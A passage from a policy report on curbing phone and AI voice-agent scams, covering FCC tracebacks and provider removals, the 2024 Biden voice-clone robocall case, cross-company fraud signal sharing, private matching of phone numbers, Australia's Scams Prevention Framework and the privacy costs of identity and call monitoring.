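| Providers that ignored three or more requests | 94 | 77 |
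| Completed traces that ended with the caller warned or cut off | 84% | 69% |
| Average number of hops | 5.9 | 4.9 |

An AI agent's call could fall into either of the first two rows, since it sounds live to the person who reports it. The drop from 84% to 69% is the most worrying change. Even the lower figure overstates how well the process works, because warnings count the same as disconnections, and a scammer who is warned can carry on or move to another provider.

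Scammers or their providers seem to obstruct some traces. The group found impostor providers that had registered web domains resembling those of real phone companies, and it now holds responsible the provider that named the impostor. More companies also claimed they could not find the traced call on their networks. In about 7% of completed traces in 2024, the provider said someone had broken into its customer's phone system or account and used it to make the calls.

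The group also traced 800 calls to suspected SIM boxes, which disguise internet calls as mobile ones. In *Prepared Testimony of Kevin Rupy* (2026), Rupy, a telecoms lawyer who helped develop the group, told a House committee that scammers' use of SIM boxes has one advantage, because the boxes generally need someone in the United States, whom the police can reach.

According to TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, fewer than 10% of the group's traces ended in another country in 2025, compared with about 50% in 2020. Calls from abroad may be more common than these figures suggest, because providers report their own locations, and the FCC suspects some foreign companies of setting up token offices in the United States.

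Tracebacks also supply evidence for prosecutors. USTelecom's *Industry Traceback Group’s Work Leads to Federal Conviction of Telemarketing Scammer* credits the group's work with the conviction of a man named Augustinsky, who faced up to 20 years in prison.

### Automating the trace

Adei, Madathil and colleagues (2024), at North Carolina State University, designed a system called Jäger to replace questioning providers one by one with a single search. Each provider uploads an encrypted record of every call it carries, naming the companies before and after it in the call's path. The key to a record depends on the call's details, so only someone who knows the two phone numbers and the time of the call can find it. A traceback authority must also approve the search. These limits keep the authority from browsing everyone's calls and hide each company's business partners from its rivals.

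A Jäger search takes seconds instead of hours. It also works when some providers don't take part, because the companies that exchanged calls with a missing provider identify it in their own records. However, Jäger is a research design, and phone companies would have to agree to upload records of all their calls. It would find a dishonest originating provider faster but could not make that provider identify its customer.

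### Removal from the database

The FCC can cut off a provider by removing its filing from the Robocall Mitigation Database. A phone company may accept calls directly from another provider only if that provider has a filing there. After a removal, every US phone company has two business days to stop taking the provider's calls, except emergency calls.

Ignoring a traceback request is grounds for removal, because each filer has promised, under penalty of perjury, to answer within 24 hours. On 27 August the FCC (2026) cited nine companies on these grounds, listing three to 12 unanswered requests for each. It had notified all nine on 29 September 2025 and given them 14 days to respond, and the August order gave them another 14. The agency removed eight of the nine on 13 November 2026, as Keith (2026) reported in *FCC Cuts Off 8 Providers for Ignoring Robocall Traceback Requests*.

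The companies therefore had 28 days to answer in a process that took 410 days. An originating provider with a fifth of the invented campaign's traffic would have carried 4.1 million scam calls in those 410 days. Advantage Investors, one of the eight, left its first listed requests unanswered in February 2024, more than two and a half years before it lost its place.

The FCC can move faster. It sent its first notice to a provider called Belthrough in September 2025 and removed it in March 2026. In its final order, the agency also told the companies that took Belthrough's calls to block them within 30 days, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). In June 2026 it did the same to SK Teleco, of Missoula, Montana. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Cuts SK Teleco's Access to U.S. Voice Networks* (2026) reports that the traceback group had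 traced several calls impersonating Walmart to the company in 2025. Even these cases took months, far longer than a scam campaign needs.

### The mass removals of 2025

On 25 August the FCC (2025) announced its largest removal, weeks after a first group of 185. It had removed more than 1,200 providers because their filings lacked a proper robocall plan or other information due since February 2024. According to CyberScoop, this was about half of the 2,411 companies that the agency had warned in December 2024. Many had also carried suspected illegal calls or ignored tracebacks, but these were not the grounds for removal, according to the law-firm note *FCC Enforcement Action Removes Over 1200 Providers from Robocall Mitigation Database*.

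A company that doesn't update a form for a year and a half may be hiding something, or may hardly exist. After the removals, the STI-GA, which governs call signing, checked whether any of the removed companies still held credentials under the name the FCC used or another trade name. The *2025 STIGA Public Report* (2026) says the STI-GA found only 52 possible matches and took action against a few. So most of the removed companies were probably not signing calls themselves. Some could still have sent unsigned traffic, but the FCC surely shut down fewer than 1,200 working robocall operations.

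According to Keith, the number of companies removed since January 2025 had passed 1,400 by November 2026. That includes 14 that the FCC (2026) removed on 2 September, again because they had not corrected their filings.

### Coming back under a new name

A removed company can't file again unless two FCC bureaus agree. But the bar applies only to the company, so its owners can register another one. They could also return as ordinary customers of a provider that doesn't vet them.

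In October 2021 the FCC sent a cease-and-desist letter to two related companies, PZ and Illum. In February 2023 it warned the industry about One Eye LLC, which it described as an attempt by repeat offenders to evade enforcement. One Eye then ignored the agency's notices, and the FCC ordered the companies directly downstream to block its traffic, according to Cloud Communications Alliance's *FCC orders voice service providers to block or cease accepting traffic*. In May 2024 the agency gave the people behind these companies the collective name Royal Tiger so that other providers could watch for them under any company name.

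Three of the eight companies removed in November, Summit Industries, Globe Tech Solutions and Alpha Stream, had entered the database on the same day, 11 April 2024, under consecutive filing numbers. This suggests they may have been connected, but the FCC doesn't say so, and one agent filing for three separate clients would produce the same pattern. Reliable ownership data would show whether they were.

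Nobody appears to have published a count of how many removed operators return. Rupy reports that tracebacks in 2025 identified an average of 30 or more new providers a month. Many of these must be ordinary companies that happened to carry a scam call. Others had filed under the stolen identity of a real company, and removing such a filing does little harm to the person behind it.

### Making phone companies check each other

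Under the know-your-upstream-provider (KYUP) rule, a phone company must take "reasonable and effective steps" to make sure that the companies sending it calls are not using it to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. The rule puts the duty on the companies best placed to act quickly, since they can refuse calls without waiting for an FCC order, but those companies also earn money from the calls.

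The case of Advantage Investors shows how little the rule can achieve. Between January and early August 2025, traces of calls impersonating well-known brands identified it at least 70 times as the company that had taken a call directly from a provider that then wouldn't respond to the trace. The attorneys general's task force wrote to Advantage on 7 August 2025, asking for an explanation within 21 days. The FCC removed the company 15 months later because it had itself failed to answer requests from 2024, not because of the calls it had accepted.

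The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) summarises the May 2026 proposals, which would replace the general duty with specific ones. A provider would have to collect and verify detailed information from each company that sends it calls, and check that the company complies with FCC rules. It would then have to monitor the traffic and refuse service to any company that is, or is likely to be, a source of illegal calls.

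Requiring providers to act against likely sources of scam calls would help most, because a downstream provider could stop a campaign after a few tracebacks. It could also hurt honest firms. A small provider with one fraudulent customer might seem a likely source to every company it connects with and lose all its connections at once, even though it would have dropped the customer if asked.

In July 2026 the FCC turned to the database itself, which has more than 11,000 filings. Several of the questions in its notice, FCC 26-49, concern operators who change names. The agency asks whether providers should have to disclose:

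- business names they have used in the past three years
- everyone who owns 10% or more of the company
- any investigation in the past five years of the company, its leaders, or other companies those people have led
- whether another phone company has refused them service, and why

In its plan, the FCC also asks whether to require copies of leaders' identity documents and the address of a real place of business, not a mail-forwarding service or an office shared by unrelated firms. An operator who has used a stolen identity will lie on these questions too. The answers would still help investigators compare owners and addresses across filings, but only if the FCC checks them before letting a company into the database. State attorneys general had already complained about false addresses in the database, and 49 of them have sent suggestions on this plan, according to Law360's *49 AGs Give FCC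 Tips On Strengthening Robocall Database*.

On 19 November 2026, the FCC adopted its new certifications for internet-based phone companies that get numbers directly from the national numbering system instead of renting them from another phone company. The certifications focus on national security, and Telecompaper reports that they apply to existing holders as well as new ones. The commission also barred several Chinese telecoms firms from direct access, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Fed up with robocalls?* The rules would hardly affect the invented bank scammer, who rents 500 numbers from companies further down the chain.

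### The Biden robocall of January 2024

One case went through almost every stage, from voice analysis to a criminal trial. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told Democrats to save their votes for November. The caller ID showed the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was helping to run a campaign for Biden. State investigators estimated that 5,000 to 25,000 people got the call.

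Some of the calls were recorded, so analysts could study the voice. Pindrop, which sells voice-fraud detection, compared the audio with the output of more than 100 speech-synthesis systems and concluded with over 99% confidence that it came from ElevenLabs' technology. ElevenLabs suspended the account responsible within a week. The calls had ended by then, but the analysis had pointed investigators to a company that knew who its customer was.

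The traceback started from the phone records and led to Lingo Telecom, the originating provider, and then to Lingo's customer, Life Corporation, a Texas company. New Hampshire's attorney general named both firms on 6 February, 16 days after the calls. Lingo cut off Life Corporation's service when it learned of the investigation.

Life Corporation had placed the calls for Steve Kramer, a political consultant. His role became public later that month, when Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, said Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording. Kramer admitted his role and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. He had recently worked for the campaign of Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals, which condemned the calls.

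In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the spoofed caller ID. Lingo had settled a month earlier for $1 million, half of what the agency first proposed and about $250 for each of the 3,978 calls that Lingo signed at the wrong level. At the $1,000 per call that the FCC proposed in May 2026, the base penalty would have been almost $4 million.

Kramer said he would not pay. The FCC can't compel payment of a fine itself, so the Justice Department has to sue for it. Only Lingo had agreed to pay, and its share was $1 million of the $7 million in penalties.

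New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, on 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate. Kramer had admitted being behind the calls, so prosecutors did not have to prove it at the trial. The defence argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not approved it. In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on every charge.

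## Sharing signals between companies

Investigators found the people behind the Biden robocall by combining information from a voice analyst, a speech-synthesis service and several phone companies, but only after the calls had ended. Companies can also exchange information while a scam is running. Fraud teams use the word "signal" for information that helps another company recognise the same fraudster, such as a phone number, a payment account, a script or a voice sample.

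### What pooling adds in the invented campaign

In the earlier scoring example, one carrier saw 20 calls a day from each of the 500 numbers and gave a typical number 34 points, below the 40 needed for a warning label. If five such carriers combined their counts, they would see 100 calls a day from each number, and the same rules would give it 50 points before anyone complained.

Complaints would also add up faster. One call in 100 leads to a complaint or reaches a honeypot, so in a day a single carrier would have such evidence against 18% of the numbers, and the five together would have it against 63%. Together they would have two or more complaints or honeypot calls for about 26% of the numbers, enough to block them.

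The scammer could escape again by renting 5,000 numbers, which would cost about $300 more a day. Each number would then make ten calls a day and score about 22 points, even when companies pool their counts. Companies therefore gain more from sharing signals that are more expensive for scammers to replace.

| Signal | Who holds it | What it can connect | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling number | Phone companies, the voice-agent platform, the victim | Calls to different carriers' customers | A new one costs about $2 a month, and the old one may pass to an honest subscriber |
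| Payment account | The platform and the originating providers; the victim's bank, for the account that received the money | Accounts at different companies | The card may be stolen, or belong to an agency with many honest clients |
| Script | The platform and the model host | Campaigns that have changed their numbers and accounts | Software can reword it, and real banks use similar words |
| Voice sample | The speech-synthesis service | Accounts that clone the same person | It is no help with ready-made voices, which many honest customers use |

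If a scammer pays five originating providers from one bank account, a provider that closes the scammer's phone account after a traceback could send the payment details to the other four. Each could then find the scammer's phone account in its own billing records.

### A tip from WhatsApp

OpenAI published an example of companies sharing signals on 31 July 2026. Earlier that year, WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, gave OpenAI a lead that investigators followed to a group of ChatGPT accounts. The accounts very likely originated in Cambodia, probably in or near Poipet, a city that press reports have repeatedly linked to scam compounds.

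The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and some of its members posed as police and demanded fines. Members of the network used ChatGPT to invent personas, write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram, and forge passports and legal notices. They also kept records of workers' debts and pay deductions, and in some conversations they mentioned detention and escape attempts.

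OpenAI doesn't describe the lead, but the two companies see different parts of such a scam. WhatsApp can't normally read its users' messages, but it can notice accounts that write to many strangers. OpenAI can read what its users draft but doesn't see who receives it.

OpenAI banned the accounts and took steps to keep the scammers from returning. As well as receiving information, it passed indicators to industry partners and the authorities.

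The results are much less clear. The scammers' messages suggest that they dealt with hundreds of targets and that some victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and does not know the total losses. It does not say how many accounts it banned, which partners received the indicators, or what those partners did with them. The partners' actions would be the best evidence of whether sharing the indicators helped. The network worked by text, so the case also provides little evidence of how well such a tip would work against phone calls.

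### The Global Signal Exchange and other channels

Tips like WhatsApp's depend on one company's investigators knowing whom to contact at another. A clearing house replaces these separate contacts with a single connection for each company. The largest one described here is the Global Signal Exchange, a British non-profit owned by Oxford Information Labs. It launched in January 2025 with Google as a co-founder. Its signals are mostly internet identifiers, such as web addresses, domains, IP addresses and email addresses. Cifas, a UK fraud prevention service with nearly 800 member organisations, joined in July and lists Google, Microsoft and Meta among the other participants (Cifas, 2026).

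Organisations must obtain accreditation before they join the exchange. According to its founders, members then connect their systems once and choose what to contribute and who may see it. *Confronting Scams at Scale* (Taylor and Taylor, 2026) suggests that cautious members begin with less sensitive signals, such as the addresses of scam websites.

The Global Signal Exchange grew from 50 million to 135 million signals in three months, according to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance's *Update on the Global Signal Exchange* (2025). By June 2026, it held 1.2 billion signals (Tarre, *Global Signal Exchange hailed as fraud sharing model*, 2026). These totals don't measure how many scams its members stopped.

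In one published case, the UK's National Crime Agency supplied 87 email addresses and four web addresses, which Google's staff used to find a cluster of Gmail accounts linked to a criminal network in West Africa. This led them to nearly 50,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 5,000 fake websites, according to Mobile Europe's *UK's Global Signal Exchange wins UN and hyperscalers' backing*.

The exchange chose to publicise this case, so it is probably one of its best. The case study reports no figures for money saved or accounts closed by mistake. Google was also unusually well placed to use the signals, because it could search its own vast records for related accounts. A voice-agent platform could do something similar on a smaller scale. It could use one phone number from a victim's complaint to find the account, its other 499 numbers and the agent's instructions.

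Phone companies have been slower to take part, as Taylor and Taylor acknowledge. In September 2026, Somos announced that its subsidiary XConnect would add phone-number data and live network signals to the Global Signal Exchange's internet data (*XConnect and Global Signal Exchange Partner to Tackle Multi-Service Scams*, 2026). XConnect already offers businesses checks such as whether a number has recently moved to a new SIM card. The partners have not yet reported results.

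The Aspen Institute's *Scaling Scam Prevention Through Shared Intelligence* compares 12 private signal exchanges that were operating in the United States in November 2025. Only four work across industries. One is Meta's Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange, in which Meta trades signals with banks, retailers and phone companies. Two others belong to the communications industry. The Industry Traceback Group's platform traces individual calls, and the wireless association CTIA's service covers text messages.

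Meta, the dating company Match Group and several cryptocurrency firms formed the Tech Against Scams Coalition in 2024. No phone carrier was among the founders, and the coalition is better suited to online romance and investment scams than to phone fraud.

Companies that join an exchange don't always share data. Aspen Institute's interviewees described companies that had cleared the agreements with their lawyers, and often paid for access, but didn't contribute data or answer requests. The Aspen Institute also found no standard way to measure an exchange's effect.

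Some of the few measured results come from banking. Salv, which sells a system that lets banks share information about suspects and payments, reports that about half of the cases raised on it led to at least partial recovery of the money. It also reports that one large Nordic bank raised its recovery rate from 10% to 80%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they measure money recovered after a scam, not calls prevented.

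### Comparing calls between phone networks

Phone companies can pool information without sending each other their records. An analytics company that scores calls for several carriers can combine their traffic data. Phone companies can also pool information through industry registries, such as netnumber's Fraud Prevention Registry, which a JSA press release describes as a telecom consortium against illegal robocalls and fraudulent texts.

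Shared lists of phone numbers have limited effect because a blocklist built in one place stops few of the calls that arrive elsewhere, as Prasad and colleagues found with their honeypots.

Two networks can also check a single call directly, which catches spoofing. In outline, the check works like this:

1. A call arrives at the victim's carrier showing a bank's number.
2. The carrier looks up which network serves that number and sends it a query over the internet, separately from the call.
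3. The bank's network checks whether it has a record of a call from that number to the victim at that moment.
4. If it has none, the victim's carrier can block the call or warn the victim.

Because the query travels separately from the call, old TDM circuits can't strip it out as they do a STIR/SHAKEN signature, but both networks have to take part. An honest call centre that shows its client's number would also fail the check if it placed the call through a provider other than the client's. The check would not help against the invented campaign, because the scammer rents the 500 numbers properly and the originating networks would confirm every call.

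AB Handshake, a company that sells fraud protection to phone networks, and Vodafone's purchasing arm launched a related product, Voice Protect, in July 2026. GSMA's *AB Handshake and Vodafone Launch Voice Protect* (2026) describes software that looks for suspicious traffic patterns, gives each caller a confidence score and checks the displayed number against fraud databases. The announcement doesn't mention directly comparing the two networks' call records, and it gives no call volumes or results.

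### Whether voice companies take part

None of the named participants in these exchanges is a specialist speech-synthesis service or voice-agent platform. A company could share signals without announcing it, but the public record suggests that the firms with the most information about an automated scam call mostly do not take part.

In March 2026, 11 large technology companies signed the Industry Accord Against Online Scams and Fraud and agreed to share threat intelligence through the Global Signal Exchange. The signatories listed in The Next Web's *Google, Meta, Amazon and 8 other tech giants sign global accord* include OpenAI but no phone carriers or specialist voice companies. OpenAI had joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) in December 2025, according to GASA's *OpenAI Joins the Global Anti-Scam Alliance as Foundation Member* (2025). Google sells speech synthesis and voice cloning,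 but nothing published shows that it shares signals from this business.

A survey published three months after the accord found less participation. Maxwell (2026), in *FFIS Research*, reported that AI model developers belonged to none of the 37 platforms for sharing fraud information studied for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. This appears to conflict with Google's role in the Global Signal Exchange, which the study covered, unless Maxwell meant only firms whose main business is AI models. The survey may also have collected its answers before the accord took effect.

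ElevenLabs refers crimes to the police and has worked with the company Loccus on deepfake detection, but Retell and Synthflow would not learn from either of these that ElevenLabs had closed a scammer's account.

Banks' experience suggests such a warning would have to be quick. In the RUSI survey, as Salv summarises it, criminals dropped by one bank tried to open an account at another after a median of nine days. A scammer who needs only a new login at another voice service could presumably move faster.

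### Matching customers without exposing them

The simplest way to share a signal is to send it unaltered, but this reveals information about people. A platform that sends its whole customer list to an exchange to look for matches also exposes every honest customer on it.

Many systems therefore exchange hashes. A hash function turns a phone number into a fixed-length code that is always the same for that number and can't be run backwards. Two companies can compare codes to find the numbers they have in common. They must first put the numbers in the same format, because "+1 202 555 0142" and "2025550142" produce unrelated codes. The Paypers describes a commercial network for banks, NICE Actimize's Insights Network, in which each bank hashes the identifiers before they leave its systems.

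Hashing protects phone numbers poorly because there are so few of them. In the US, the area code and the next three digits can each take at most 800 values, and the last four digits can take 10,000. That allows at most 800 × 800 × 10,000, or 6.4 billion, numbers. A computer that calculates a billion hashes a second could hash them all in less than seven seconds and build a table that matches each hash to its phone number.

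Two common fixes only partly solve this problem. Companies can add a secret key to the hash, which stops outsiders from building the table, but every member that hashes its own list needs the key and could do the same. Companies can also use a deliberately slow hash. If each calculation took a tenth of a second, one processor would need about 20 years for all 6.4 billion numbers, but a thousand processors would need about a week.

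Private matching, also called private set intersection, gives stronger protection. In one version, the first company keeps a secret number *a* and the second keeps a secret number *b*.

1. The first company hashes each phone number *x* on its list to get *h(x)*, raises the result to the power *a*, and sends *h(x)ᵃ*.
2. The second company raises these values to the power *b*, which gives *h(x)ᵃᵇ*, and returns them in the same order.
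3. The second company also sends the values *h(y)ᵇ* for the numbers *y* on its own list.
4. The first company raises those to the power *a*, which gives *h(y)ᵇᵃ*.
5. Because the order of the powers makes no difference, a phone number on both lists produces the same final value, and the first company can see which of its numbers matched.

The companies do this arithmetic in a system where nobody can feasibly work out the secret power from the result. Neither company can build a table of the other's numbers on its own, because it lacks the other's secret. A dishonest member could still submit all 6.4 billion numbers as its list and see which matched, so the system has to limit the size and number of requests. At 50,000 numbers per request, a member would need 128,000 requests to test them all.

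Banks have begun testing related methods. FF News' *Swift AI Innovation Creates Blueprint for Banks to Stop Fraud Faster* reports that Swift, the network that carries messages between banks, and 13 financial institutions used privacy-enhancing technology to check intelligence about suspicious accounts across borders in real time. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) argues that such techniques could help most with unknown risks. Existing partnerships between banks and governments already handle known threats well, but the need to protect privacy limits large-scale data matching to discover new ones.

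No form of exact matching can recognize a script after the scammer changes one word. Companies would have to compare scripts by meaning and voices by voiceprint. Both methods give a degree of similarity instead of a yes or no, so they produce more false matches than exact matching.

### Confidence, expiry and correction

A company that receives a signal needs to know how much to trust it. An account closure after a completed traceback is much better evidence than one customer complaint. An exchange can attach a confidence score to each entry, but the receiving company also needs to know the reason for the score to decide whether to slow an account or ban it.

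When companies repeat each other's reports, weak evidence can look strong. Suppose Retell reports a payment card because of one complaint, and Synthflow blocks the card because of that report and then reports it too. A third platform would see two reports and might treat them as independent confirmation, though both come from the same complaint. To prevent this, each entry should record where its evidence originally came from. NICE Actimize's network shows a fraud tag only when several institutions have confirmed it, which is a sensible rule if each has its own evidence.

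Signals also go out of date at different speeds. In the invented campaign, the scammer replaces about 90 flagged numbers a night. After a month, a shared list would hold about 2,700 abandoned numbers, which phone companies would gradually assign to new customers. An entry for a rented number should probably lapse within weeks unless someone reports new abuse. A government ID that a scammer used can stay useful as a signal for years, but if it was stolen, its real owner will need a way to clear their name.

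When a company discovers a mistake in a shared signal, the correction has to reach everyone who acted on that signal, so the exchange needs to give each signal an identifier and log who received it. Tarre reports that in June 2026 the Global Signal Exchange added a tool that lets members send feedback on large numbers of signals. The tool could help remove bad signals, but only if members use it and recipients lift the blocks they have already imposed.

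### Legal limits

Companies often cite the law as a reason not to share signals. In the United States, section 222 of the Communications Act restricts what a carrier may do with records of its customers' calls, but allows it to use and disclose them to protect customers and other carriers from fraudulent or unlawful use of the service. That exception should cover one phone company warning another about a robocaller, though a cautious lawyer might doubt that it covers sending call records to a speech-synthesis service.

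European data protection law recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, provided a company uses only what is strictly necessary. Sharing data across borders is harder. Of the platforms in Maxwell's survey, 91% considered cross-border sharing very important or essential, but most reported no significant cooperation with foreign counterparts. Maxwell blames a lack of explicit legal routes, incompatible data formats and the absence of an international body in charge. According to Salv, only two of the 37 platforms send personal data from one country to another.

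Competition law matters because the companies in an exchange are often rivals. If ten voice-agent platforms agreed to refuse the same customer, the customer could accuse them of a boycott. The companies that govern US call signing fear the same accusation when they shut out other phone companies. Members can reduce the risk by sharing facts and deciding separately how to act on them.

Governments can also collect signals themselves. In November 2026, the US Justice Department and Department of Homeland Security announced a Threat Disruption Center with a direct channel for private organisations that work with victims. *DOJ, DHS partner on new unit tackling scams and cybercrime* (Greig, 2026) reports that the first results include action against more than 1,600 scam websites and the listing of over 6,600 cryptocurrency wallets.

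### Australia's duty to report

Apart from answering traceback requests, US phone companies can mostly choose whether to share what they know about scams. Australian law imposes a broader duty. The Scams Prevention Framework initially covers banks, telecommunications companies and digital platforms. They must report "actionable scam intelligence" to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, which can pass it to other affected companies. According to Parliament of Australia's *Provisions of the bill*, a company has such intelligence when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam.

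If the invented campaign called Australians, the first carrier to suspect it would have to report it. The ACCC could then alert the other carriers and the bank whose name the agent was using. Companies must also investigate the suspicious activity and identify affected customers (Australian Treasury, 2026).

The framework also protects companies that act on a suspicion. Mondaq's *The new Scams Prevention Framework* describes a safe harbour from civil liability for up to 28 days after the intelligence becomes actionable. During that time, a carrier could suspend the scammer's numbers and investigate without risking a lawsuit for breach of contract. While the law was still a bill, the National Law Review argued that reports made under the duty would not breach Australia's Privacy Act because they would count as disclosures required by law.

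Most of this has not started yet. The legal instrument that brought the three sectors under the framework took effect on 23 May 2026, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). The main duties begin on 31 March 2027, with penalties of up to A$50 million per contravention, according to Gilbert + Tobin (2026). The country's financial complaints authority will begin hearing scam disputes under the framework on the same date, according to Broker News' *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (2026).

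Australian Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026) explains that the reporting duty has no effect until the government makes rules on what companies must send and how. The government plans to have it working by the end of 2027, so for up to nine months the framework will require Australian carriers to detect and disrupt scams but not yet to report them to the ACCC. Treasury also asked whether phone companies had other ways to share information about scam calls quickly, and what rules would support them.

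The framework may also exclude voice companies. Treasury's draft rules would cover a digital platform only if it had at least 200,000 monthly active users in Australia and its corporate group had more than A$1 billion in global revenue. A specialist voice-agent platform could easily fall below both thresholds, and would then have to report a scammer only if Australia treated it as a telecommunications company.

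## What the measures cost in privacy

Companies have to examine records about many honest people to find a few scammers. These records include identity documents, conversations, voiceprints and call histories, any of which can hurt someone if it reaches the wrong person.

Fraud also violates people's privacy. Someone who falls for the invented bank call gives a stranger a password and a security code, and the scammer's software can keep a transcript of everything else they say. People who reported scam calls to the FTC in 2025 lost a median of $1,835, more than for any other contact method, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026). A privacy rule that let more of these calls through would also harm people.

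### Identity records

Under the FCC's know-your-customer (KYC) proposal, phone companies would keep every new or renewing customer's address and government ID number until four years after the customer leaves. Someone who changes phone company every two years would therefore have an ID number on file at three companies at any time, and a prepaid customer who switches every six months would have one on file at nine. In *FNPRM on Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), a letter from 18 organisations, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Privacy Information Center say that people who lack ID are also the most likely to switch services.

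Phone companies have failed to protect customers' personal records before. CDT and EPIC's *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026) cites a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed Social Security and driver's licence numbers and affected about 77 million people. T-Mobile settled the resulting lawsuit for $350 million, or about $4.50 a person. *Comments of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) describes a leak that AT&T disclosed in 2024. It affected 7.6 million current account holders and more than 65 million former customers, who made up nearly nine in ten of the total.

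The rule would change less for customers with postpaid mobile plans because, as the National Consumer Law Center points out, carriers already collect ID from them for the credit checks they usually run. Most of the new records would come from prepaid and internet-calling customers, and many would be held by small companies with fewer resources to protect them.

The FCC also asks whether the records could help police investigate drug trafficking, espionage and influence operations. Such uses might be worthwhile, but they make it harder to judge the plan as a measure against robocalls and give agencies a reason to want records on people who make very few calls.

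Groups disagree more sharply over who may see the records. The National Consumer Law Center would require providers to disclose a customer's identity within 24 hours of a traceback request, unless they had good cause for delay. Those requests can come from the industry's traceback group, the FCC or the police. CDT and EPIC want police to go through the legal process first, and the trade group INCOMPAS (2026) says providers should not have to give up customer information without a lawful order. EPIC also warns that some abusers are police officers or have connections in law enforcement. Limiting the 24-hour rule to business and high-volume accounts would keep most of its benefit, since those accounts can place the most scam calls.

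### People who need an unlisted phone

The FCC asks whether to reject post office boxes and mail-forwarding addresses because scammers use them to hide. For someone leaving an abusive partner, "access to a phone is often access to safety itself", the National Network to End Domestic Violence told the FCC in a comment that CDT and EPIC quote. A survivor may use a post office box or a substitute address from a state confidentiality programme.

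Under a 2010 Treasury ruling, which CDT and EPIC cite, a bank can record the address of the state agency that runs a survivor's confidentiality programme instead of the survivor's home address. The FCC could adopt the same exception, but it would not help survivors who have never enrolled in such a programme or whose abuser has taken their documents.

A whistleblower who buys a prepaid phone to call a reporter needs anonymity because the employer or agency they are exposing might obtain the carrier's records through a lawsuit or subpoena. The Society of Environmental Journalists and the Radio Television Digital News Association both signed the letter to the FCC.

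Other people have no accepted ID. EFF and ACLU cite an estimate from a University of Maryland survey that about 2.6 million adult US citizens have no government photo ID. CDT and EPIC cite an earlier analysis from the same university that puts the figure at more than seven million, including people whose ID has expired. Neither figure includes noncitizens.

For customers who can't give the second phone number on the FCC's list, INCOMPAS suggests accepting a verified email address instead. It also opposes recording the internet address from which a high-volume customer calls, saying this would "raise substantial privacy concerns" and give investigators little they could use. Those addresses change constantly, and a caller can disguise them.

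The groups are closer to agreement than the argument over "burner phones" suggests.

- EFF and ACLU want the FCC to abandon the collection of every customer's information.
- CDT and EPIC would accept stricter checks on high-volume callers, bulk buyers of numbers and foreign customers.
- The National Consumer Law Center, with four other consumer groups, would require ID for internet calling, postpaid mobile plans and bulk sales of SIM cards, but not for traditional landlines or a prepaid phone from a shop.
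- The American Bankers Association asked for strong checks on business callers, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA supports FCC ‘Know Your Customer’ proposal for originating providers* (2026).

The bankers' evidence also concerns large-scale callers. They identified a provider that opened in July 2025 and within two months put more than 136 million calls on the network in a single month, most of them illegal. The FCC could regulate such companies without requiring ID from someone buying one prepaid phone, so it could exempt retail prepaid sales without losing much of its support.

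Whether to check the identity of every internet-calling customer is harder to settle. The National Consumer Law Center argues that such checks would silence nobody, because anyone with internet calling also has broadband and can use apps such as Signal or WhatsApp. But these apps normally require a phone number at sign-up and can't call a shelter's ordinary phone line. The argument therefore holds only if people can still buy a prepaid phone without ID, which the group also wants.

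### Conversations

A business that uses a voice-agent platform agrees in the terms of service to let the platform read its calls, but a patient who answers a clinic's automated call may never have heard of the platform.

Human review adds to the intrusion. In the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 accounts, a classifier flagged 19 scammers and about 100 honest customers. If a reviewer read ten conversations from each flagged account, they would read about 1,000 conversations between honest businesses and the people they called. Reviewers could read fewer of these by starting with the agent's instructions and opening transcripts only if the instructions left doubt.

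In the United States, the federal Wiretap Act generally forbids intercepting the content of a call unless one person on the call consents. It also lets a phone company monitor calls to protect its own service, but bars random monitoring except for quality checks. About a dozen states, including California, generally require everyone's consent to record or listen in on a private call.

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of calls, and its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data in general. They apply to live scam detection roughly as follows.

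| Who analyses the call | US federal law | States that require everyone's consent | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's carrier | Its customer can consent; without that, scanning all calls probably counts as random monitoring | The caller must agree too, for example by staying on the line after an announcement | Both people must consent, unless a national law authorises the analysis |
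| Voice-agent platform | The business using the agent is a party to the call and can consent | The person called needs notice at the start | The platform needs a lawful basis for its own fraud checks and must tell people about them |
| The user's own phone | The user is a party and can consent | Unclear if the phone analyses the call without recording it; a warning tone lowers the risk | Purely personal use falls outside the GDPR, which still covers a company that receives the data |

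A carrier can't tell which callers are scammers until it has analysed their calls, so where the law requires consent from everyone on a call, it would have to ask every caller. Announcing the analysis would also alert scammers, who could then hang up and call people whose carriers don't check.

In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a lawsuit over Google software that processed customer-service calls for other companies. The judge held that Google's ability to use callers' words for its own purposes was enough, at that stage, to treat it as an outside listener. A platform could reduce this legal risk by promising to use transcripts only on each customer's behalf. That would make it harder to compare conversations across accounts, which is how the platform would notice the same bank scam script running under 500 names.

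### Voiceprints

A cloning service has to make a voiceprint of an uploaded voice before it can compare that voice with its blocked list. If the customer only had to tick a box to confirm the speaker's consent, the speaker may never have agreed. The check would then collect biometric data from someone it is meant to protect, such as a grandchild whose voice a scammer wants to imitate.

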